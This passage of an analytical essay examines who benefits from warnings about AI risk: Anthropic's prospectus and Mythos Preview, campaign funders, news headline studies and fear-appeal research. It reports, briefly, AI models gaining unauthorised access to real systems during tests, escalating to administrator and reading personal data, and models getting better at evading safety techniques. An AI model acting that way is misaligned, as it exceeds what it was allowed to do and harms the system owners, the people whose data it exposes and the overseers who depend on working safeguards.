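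### What the companies pay, and whether they mean it

Warnings can hurt a company by prompting regulation, which they are supposed to help it shape. The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence after the September warnings. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Jones acknowledged that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype", and wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in." A strict treaty would harm Anthropic's core business plan, which Mowshowitz reads as recursive self-improvement, with AI helping to build the next AI. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

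Politicians can also retaliate. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety had attracted criticism from influential political figures and could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic's most expensive dispute with the US government is weaker evidence about the effects of warnings, because it was about how a customer could use the product, and a company that had never mentioned extinction could have the same dispute. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

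A company that tells its researchers their work may be catastrophic will also lose some of them, and some will resign publicly. Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Insiders respond to the theory that their warnings are marketing by saying their fear is sincere. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, and Evan Hubinger backed him up under his own name. Some observers think the public hears a softened version of the warnings. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus to sound like a normal company.

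This reply works against critics who accuse the insiders of lying, but the more careful critics don't make that accusation. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and thinks a message can be both alarmist and an advertisement even when the risk is real. Ball suspects the technologists have come to believe their own myth. A person can sincerely hold a belief partly because it is flattering, and it is flattering for engineers to believe they are building something that could end the world, because it implies that their work is very important.

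An incentive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. If companies warn 90% of the time when there is danger and 30% of the time when there isn't, a warning is three times as likely in the dangerous case. Hearing one should raise the reader's odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. If warnings are so profitable that companies issue them 90% of the time in either case, hearing one should leave the estimate at 10%. People who say "they profit from saying it, so it isn't true" are treating an uninformative warning as evidence of safety.

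It makes sense to give more weight to a warning when the speaker loses something by giving it, as Coxon did, and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could check one warning of this kind. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said showed "a leap" in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their own software first. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

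The announcement was superb publicity. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that major companies and governments around the world had been "clamoring" for access to such models. It also got governments moving. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). So one warning produced both the attention and the appetite for rules that critics describe. (Anthropic presumably gave up some sales by restricting the model. How much is unclear, because a company that is short of computing power, as Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests Anthropic could be, can't serve every customer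 anyway.)

Sceptics had a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release, then published in full nine months later. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic's Jack Clark, who explained the GPT-2 decision when he was OpenAI's policy director, co-wrote a report on self-improving AI that appeared three days after Anthropic first filed for its share sale. The timing proves little, since a company that constantly issues warnings will have issued one close to almost any date. Tech Trenches' better point is that an unauthorised group got around the restriction on the first day by using a contractor's access. *Against credulous AI hype*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read everything a company publishes about a new model as advertising for customers and investors, and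 treat it with significant scepticism.

The most thorough check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since someone can notice a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

On exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good, and Epoch found understandable reasons for the confusion. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5. Others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, so they couldn't show which was better.

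The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, or about 3.6 times as many. That looks like a triumph for the model until one remembers the credits. If the organisations had spent three times as much on searching, and the new model found only 20% more flaws per dollar, the result would be the same:

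3 × 1.2 = 3.6

Outsiders don't know the real split. Epoch cites the maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

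Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the simulations couldn't show whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

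Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, faced criticism for an excited video about Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he said he was "50/50" on it. That seems about right for Anthropic's two-part claim, since Epoch's evidence supports one half well and leaves the other doubtful. The reaction to Mythos was exaggerated more than its capabilities were. Isaac Evans, the head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but told Insurance Journal that what people know about its use in the field didn't justify the response.

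The warning about Mythos Preview brought Anthropic attention that most companies would pay a lot for, and the danger was still partly real, so a profitable warning isn't necessarily empty. But hacking is unusually easy to check, because a program either breaks in or doesn't. Being right about hacking doesn't make Anthropic's staff reliable about extinction.

### What Anthropic told its investors

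Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that describes the risks of the investment. Investors can sue if the document misstates or omits an important fact, so companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in a podcast interview. When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, many people read it to see whether the company's warnings about AI remained after legal review.

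Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the same phrase from a draft in September.

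The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of alarm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of the equivalent section in Meta's filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. But much of the section concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers, and the equivalent section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company not associated with catastrophic risk, is 50,400 words long. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's section mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

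The legal penalty is a good test of a statement only if the statement could turn out to be false. The table shows the results of that test for several of Anthropic's disclosures.

| What Anthropic told investors | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| People have raised concerns that AI could pose existential risks | Only that nobody had raised them |
| Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests | Fewer or more models, or no such access |
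| It found no evidence that those models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks | Evidence in its own records that they did |
| Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | Test results that show no such change |
| Its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline as a result" | Almost nothing, because of "may" |

The sentence about existential risk would be true even if AI were harmless, because plenty of people at Anthropic have raised the concern. It gives a partial trigger and a victim, but no steps leading to harm and no probability, so the filing can't confirm Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. The filing gives much better support to the early steps of the argument, because it describes break-ins that Anthropic would be in trouble for inventing. In one, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials,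 changed system settings and read an individual's personal information.

Lawyers also have a reason to include frightening possibilities that they consider remote, because an investor who loses money can sue over a risk the company hid but has little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is therefore stronger evidence where the company admits an embarrassing fact than where it lists something terrible that might happen. Its first pages carry the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

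Some of the filing does read like criti-hype, with the danger and the sales pitch in the same sentence. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," the founders wrote in their letter to shareholders, adding that anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good. But the filing mentions extinction only briefly, which would be strange in a document meant to sell shares if extinction were a major selling point. Defenders of the sales-pitch theory can answer that investors had already heard the dramatic version elsewhere. The share sale went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press, so the warnings didn't scare everyone off. But the sale can't settle the question, because nobody knows what buyers would have paid without the warnings.

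Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a disclosure about insurance that is more concrete than the filing's warning about extinction. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. If so, much of the loss would fall on people who had never bought a share. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to those people, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them. The omission is partly due to the law, because a prospectus covers harm to the public mainly where it could cost shareholders money. Extinction fits badly into such a document because, as The State of AI observed before the filing appeared, securities law assumes that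 the worst outcome is financial.

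## What campaign groups, newsrooms and opponents of regulation gain

Like AI companies, other groups can benefit from the way people talk about AI risk. Campaign groups need attention and money, newsrooms need readers, and people who oppose new rules need a reason to reject them. Naming these motives is easier than showing that alarming language, or accusing others of it, brings the benefit.

### Who pays for the warnings

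The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to report who finances the people who warn of doom. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces much of the campaigning to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and many meet on the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to direct charity to where it does the most good. Weiss-Blatt names three main funders: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She attributes to them the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

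The largest gift she mentions is a cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. The institute, which published a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, has more than 35 full-time staff, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026) itself. If each of 35 people cost $300,000 a year, the payroll would be about $10.5 million, and half a billion dollars would cover it for more than 45 years. (The institute also makes grants, so the money won't last that long.)

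A campaign group funded by a few rich people has to keep their confidence, but it doesn't have to frighten the public into donating. Those donors were presumably worried about AI before they gave. This weakens the idea that campaigners exaggerate to bring in donations. But if the donors care most about extinction, the group has a reason to keep talking about it even when the public isn't interested.

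Weiss-Blatt also says that campaigners have replaced talk of "human extinction" and "superintelligence" with talk of national security and "catastrophic dual-use" (dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications). She sees this as moving the goalposts. But campaigners of every kind choose words to suit an audience, and an AI system that helps someone make a weapon is a different danger from one that escapes control. A group can believe both dangers are real and mention the one that a senator is more likely to act on.

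### The case against talking about extinction

Some people who fear extinction think campaigners should stop leading with it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and recommend talking about nearer harms, above all to jobs and children. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a nonprofit founded in 2025), the campaign agency Blue State, and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations.

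The Seismic Foundation describes its work as using media to raise awareness and "create urgency", and Blue State runs campaigns for clients, so both benefit if people conclude that AI safety needs better-designed campaigns. However, the team regards extinction as a real possibility and says that early warnings of it moved its own members to act, so they would probably have been pleased to find that such warnings also work on other people.

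The paper gives three psychological reasons why they might not: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI warnings.

The paper does include data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but remained very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. This is suggestive, though someone who wants a law on AI may have no reason to search for "AI regulation".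 The data also end a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts drew far more attention than the paper's findings would suggest, although attention isn't the same as political action. AI agents had recently broken into a real company, which may have made the old warning easier to take seriously.

In the polls in the paper, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. But if they are close to right, the themes differ in how likely people are to act, not in how much they worry.

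To measure that, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using a method called maximum difference scaling. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people likeliest to do something, such as sign a petition. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times:

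1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

In the method's simplest form, the score of a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Jobs came out on top, children also did very well, and existential risk had the lowest average.

These scores only rank the 18 messages against one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last. The ranking could have been the same whether all the messages made people eager to sign a petition or none did. The test therefore can't support the paper's claim that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". Supporting that claim would have required a comparison group that saw no message and a count of real signatures.

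The summary of the results is also too sweeping. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it.

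The results also don't fit well with the idea that people shut out reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and people in focus groups kept bringing up teenage suicides when they talked about children. Perhaps the extinction messages did badly because people couldn't picture how extinction would happen, whereas they know what a weapon does. The test wasn't designed to check this, and the team suspects that worries about global security raised the scores for the weapons messages. A better test would compare two extinction messages of equal length, only one of which explains how extinction would happen.

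Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political action. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about the risk to jobs but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", as a way to raise AI's political importance. A campaign that follows this advice knowingly benefits from its audience's mistake. Its message could be alarmist by the definition used here, even though the harm is real, recent and easy to explain, because the audience would infer a higher risk than the story supports.

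The strategy also depends on whether anger about present harms leads to rules against catastrophic ones. The paper's example is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. Public pressure over chatbots and suicide could similarly produce safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might help with larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this pressure could also lead only to age limits. A rule about testing products before release might also do little about a system that causes damage during the tests, as OpenAI's models did when they got into Hugging Face.

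If extinction is the least effective subject for winning over the public, groups such as MIRI that keep talking about it probably have some other reason for doing so. This is modest evidence that they mean what they say, though they could instead be trying to please donors.

### When campaigners turn on a company

Campaigners and AI companies have common roots. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Critics sometimes go further and treat the two groups as partners who both profit from fear, but in November 2026 some of the best-known campaigners tried to damage the reputation of the company that talks most about safety.

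On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's three supporting charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

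The signatories include the heads of the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, who all want much tighter limits on AI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Gary Marcus, who doesn't believe AI will kill everyone. The statement doesn't mention extinction, so people who disagree about whether AI will cause it could all sign.

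This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a partnership. A company preparing to sell shares wants buyers to trust it, and the campaigners chose that week to say buyers shouldn't. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further the next day. He complained in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. If fear of extinction were simply good for business, a campaigner wouldn't have to press Amodei to express it.

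Messages with opposite aims can still have the same effect. The statement accepts that Anthropic might succeed in building AI that improves itself, and an investor who cares only about returns could take that as a recommendation to invest.

The campaigners also stood to gain from the timing, since a record share sale draws reporters from all over the world. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and said that the Center had led the statement. Six days earlier, the Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that the Center had "joined" a coalition. Both can be true, but the press release makes the protest look more spontaneous. If readers discount a company's announcements because it wants publicity, the same reasoning applies to a campaign group's press releases.

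### What a negative word is worth to a newsroom

Most newsrooms need people to click on their stories. The best evidence on whether bad news attracts clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait, headlines written mainly to make people curious enough to click. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks.

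In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed these experiments, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. They registered their hypotheses before they saw the main data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. After removing tests that didn't compare headlines, they had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen more than 205 million times. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so a grim subject couldn't explain the difference in clicks.

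In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average headline got clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so for every 100,000 views, one more negative word would mean

1,390 × 1.023 ≈ 1,422 clicks

or 32 extra. That is worth having for a site with millions of visitors, but other features of a headline matter much more. In one experiment, the best headline for a story had a click rate of 0.92% and another had 0.21%.

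Robertson and colleagues also used word lists to study particular emotions. The table shows how the odds of a click change when a headline has one standard deviation more of each kind of word. A standard deviation is a typical amount of variation between headlines.

| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative | +1.5% |
| Positive | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
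| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |

Negative words in headlines made people slightly more likely to click, but words of fear made them slightly less likely to, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The study is therefore poor evidence that frightening headlines about AI attract clicks, although people might cite it for that.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its tests had probably not assigned headlines at random, most likely because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while. When Robertson's team left those tests out, its main results hardly changed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) also found that negative emotion words brought more clicks. It used the same archive, so it confirms the analysis but doesn't show that readers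 of other websites behave the same way.

Results differ when success is measured in other ways. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, with no overall effect on shares. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) did find more sharing of negative articles, but it counted links that users post themselves, whereas the Facebook study counted responses to posts by news organisations. The Facebook study also compares different stories, and many people will read about a fatal accident but not press "like". An editor who wants clicks could reasonably draw the opposite lesson from one who wants reactions and comments on Facebook.

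### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies looks specifically at AI, and there appears to be no published headline experiment on it. The Upworthy data are more than a decade old and come from one unusual site. Its headlines got fewer clicks over time, possibly because readers tired of the style. A word list might also count "kill" in "AI could kill all humans" as both negative and fearful, which would have opposite effects on clicks.

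Weiss-Blatt gives examples of alarming AI stories that drew many readers. Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote that an article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. A Microsoft executive said the New York Times article about a disturbing conversation with the company's chatbot was one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

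These examples make it plausible that frightening AI stories attract readers, but they are all successes, and people don't publicize the frightening articles that few people read. The Guardian comparison is the most useful because it includes a less popular article, but the two articles differed in much more than tone. One headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that everyone on Earth could die "in the same second", which is more surprising than a list of benefits. Judging by the Upworthy results, a fivefold difference is also far too large to come from a few negative words.

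A newsroom could learn much about what it gains from alarmist language in a week. It would write two headlines for the same AI story, one with the gravest wording the facts allow and one that states the danger plainly, and show each reader one of them at random. It should also record how long readers stay, because a publisher needs more than clicks.

*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) recounts how Facebook began to measure the time people spent on stories and to demote those they quickly abandoned. Upworthy had about 80 million visitors in November 2013, when Facebook made the change, and about 20 million a year later. Subscriptions can also restrain clickbait, since a reader who feels cheated can cancel.

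Newsrooms may gain more from leaving out explanations than from adding frightening words. Weiss-Blatt quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources and often attract more readers. A reporter can quote a warning in ten minutes, but finding out how the harm would come about might take days and require an editor who understands the subject. Newsrooms would therefore publish warnings without explaining the threat, even if nobody there wanted to scare anyone. Ryan Heath, who covered AI for Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone to account, which is a more respectable reason for negative coverage.

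### The charge of panic

The word "alarmist" lets opponents of new rules reject a proposal without discussing the danger behind it. The most developed version of the charge is the idea of a "technopanic", which *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies to AI. Adam Thierer works at the free-market R Street Institute, and Taylor Barkley is the policy director of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology.

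They argue that extreme rhetoric pushes politicians towards strict rules, which could prevent useful inventions. They add that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue reasonably. But they define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, which would also fit an entirely justified response. The word "panic" implies excess without any measurement of the danger, much as Samuel's team called AI headlines unreasonably negative without a benchmark.

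Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs of the panic. Some concern language, such as talk of godlike machines and the end times or constant references to *The Terminator*. Another is a call for sweeping regulation, but a person can reach that policy through calm argument. If proposing strict rules counts as a sign of panic, everyone who wants them is panicking by definition.

The primer's examples have the same problem, because the list groups people by their conclusions, regardless of how they argue for them. Some examples are as extreme as the primer suggests, including Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and another person's call for a "Butlerian Jihad" (a war on computers in the *Dune* novels). But the list also includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that a superintelligence would probably drive humanity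 extinct because it was competent and had goals "misaligned with ours", not because it had turned evil. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who is also listed, argued that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones and that people would give them more and more power. Tegmark and Hendrycks might both be wrong, but they name a cause and some of the steps, so a reader can argue with them.

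The technopanic argument is itself a warning, so it should meet the same standard. In the primer's opening account, frightening rhetoric leads politicians to adopt strict rules, which harm people by preventing inventions they would have benefited from. This causal account is clearer than those in many warnings about AI. But the opening says only that rhetoric "can" motivate such rules and that they "could" chill innovation, so it gives no more idea of the probability than "AI could kill us all" does. The harm is also hard to observe, because nobody can count inventions that never happened.

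Weiss-Blatt cites a British analysis of early 2023 as evidence that the press leans towards doom. In it, 13% of AI headlines concerned helpful or positive uses, but the other 87% weren't necessarily alarming.

Her practical advice is better. She suggests that whenever a story raises fears of uncontrollable AI, reporters ask who is giving the warning, what beliefs shaped it and who pays for their work. Reporters should ask the same questions of people who say there is a panic. But neither working for a group that promotes technology nor receiving a donation from Tallinn makes someone's argument wrong.

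### Money and the White House

Opponents of AI regulation also have rich backers. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, created to help elect legislators who are reluctant to regulate AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that one network, Leading the Future, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is divided, though. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

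This spending shows that the donors expect regulation to matter to them. They may still think the dangers are real, since a company can fear both a catastrophe and a badly written law. Opponents of regulation can also campaign without accusing anyone of alarmism, by talking about jobs or competition with China instead.

President Donald Trump went further than the technopanic argument. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That word implies that somebody invented the danger, whereas people in a panic may be overreacting to something real. Accusing people of deliberate deception requires evidence about what they believe, and the public evidence, such as Coxon's decision to give up his shares, suggests that they believe their own warnings.

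The president's tone then changed. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In two months he had gone from denying the danger to acknowledging some of it, but he still opposed strong rules, so his opposition evidently didn't depend on the danger being a hoax.

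## What alarming messages do to the people who receive them

Campaigners who use alarming language and opponents who complain about it both assume that it influences people. Psychologists have tested this for about seventy years, mostly with health warnings, and a few researchers have now tested warnings about AI. They have found that a warning can raise people's sense of danger within minutes, but they have learned much less about whether people act on the warning or still feel that way a month later.

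### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by arousing fear. The leading theory of how people respond is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) gives a clear summary of it. People who receive a warning judge two things:

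1. **Threat:** how bad the harm would be, and how likely it is to happen to them.
2. **Efficacy:** whether the recommended action would work, and whether they could carry it out.

People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they believe a remedy will work, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see no good remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

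Warnings of extinction from AI look badly suited to this theory. A newspaper reader can't stop a laboratory from training a model the way a smoker can quit smoking. Readers can sign a petition or write to a legislator, but they will see the point only if they believe that many others will do the same and that the resulting law would work. Evan Hubinger's post, for example, combined a grave threat with an admission that Anthropic had no plan yet.

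Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. The team expressed the effect as a standardised difference:

d = (average with the fear appeal − average without it) / standard deviation

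The average effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. If you picked one person at random from the group that received a fear appeal and one from the comparison group, the first would be closer to the recommended position about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message did nothing. The effect is real but modest, and it was larger for some messages than for others.

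| Kind of message | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Says that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 |
| Says neither | 0.21 |
| Recommends a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| Stresses both how severe the harm is and that the audience is at risk | 0.39 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 |

These results support a weak version of the theory. Messages worked better with a remedy, but those without one still had some effect, and no type of message that the team examined backfired on average. Very frightening messages didn't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones. In 21 samples that compared them, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

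Hardly any of this research tested messages that resemble warnings about AI. Most of the samples concerned personal health. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, and the average effect in those was 0.24. The comparison of messages with and without a remedy also draws mostly on separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) rejected the optimistic reading in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, arguing that frightening people into changing their behaviour works only under "specific, rare circumstances", because people who doubt that they can cope react defensively. Both sides agree that threats have at most small effects on such people unless something else raises their confidence. Adding a sentence about a remedy may not be enough, since a smoker can read in a leaflet that quitting is possible and not believe it.

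Researchers also seldom check what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without.

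### What people believe after a warning about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with preregistered hypotheses on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant across subjects. Participants read five items about catastrophic risks, five about present harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

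The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat with 4,800 new people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
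| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was not significant after correction. Only the fall of 0.42 suggests that the headlines distracted people from present harms, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

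In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Longer texts can also change opinions quickly. For the "Doomsday" condition in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and questioned them before and after. Participants' views of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, and they became less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors for these changes, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another,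 were 147,324 and about 37 respectively. Surprisingly, the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

The result on society is firmer than the one on safety testing because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society both times. Their safety testing questions differed before and after, so some of that change could come from the questions. They also compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

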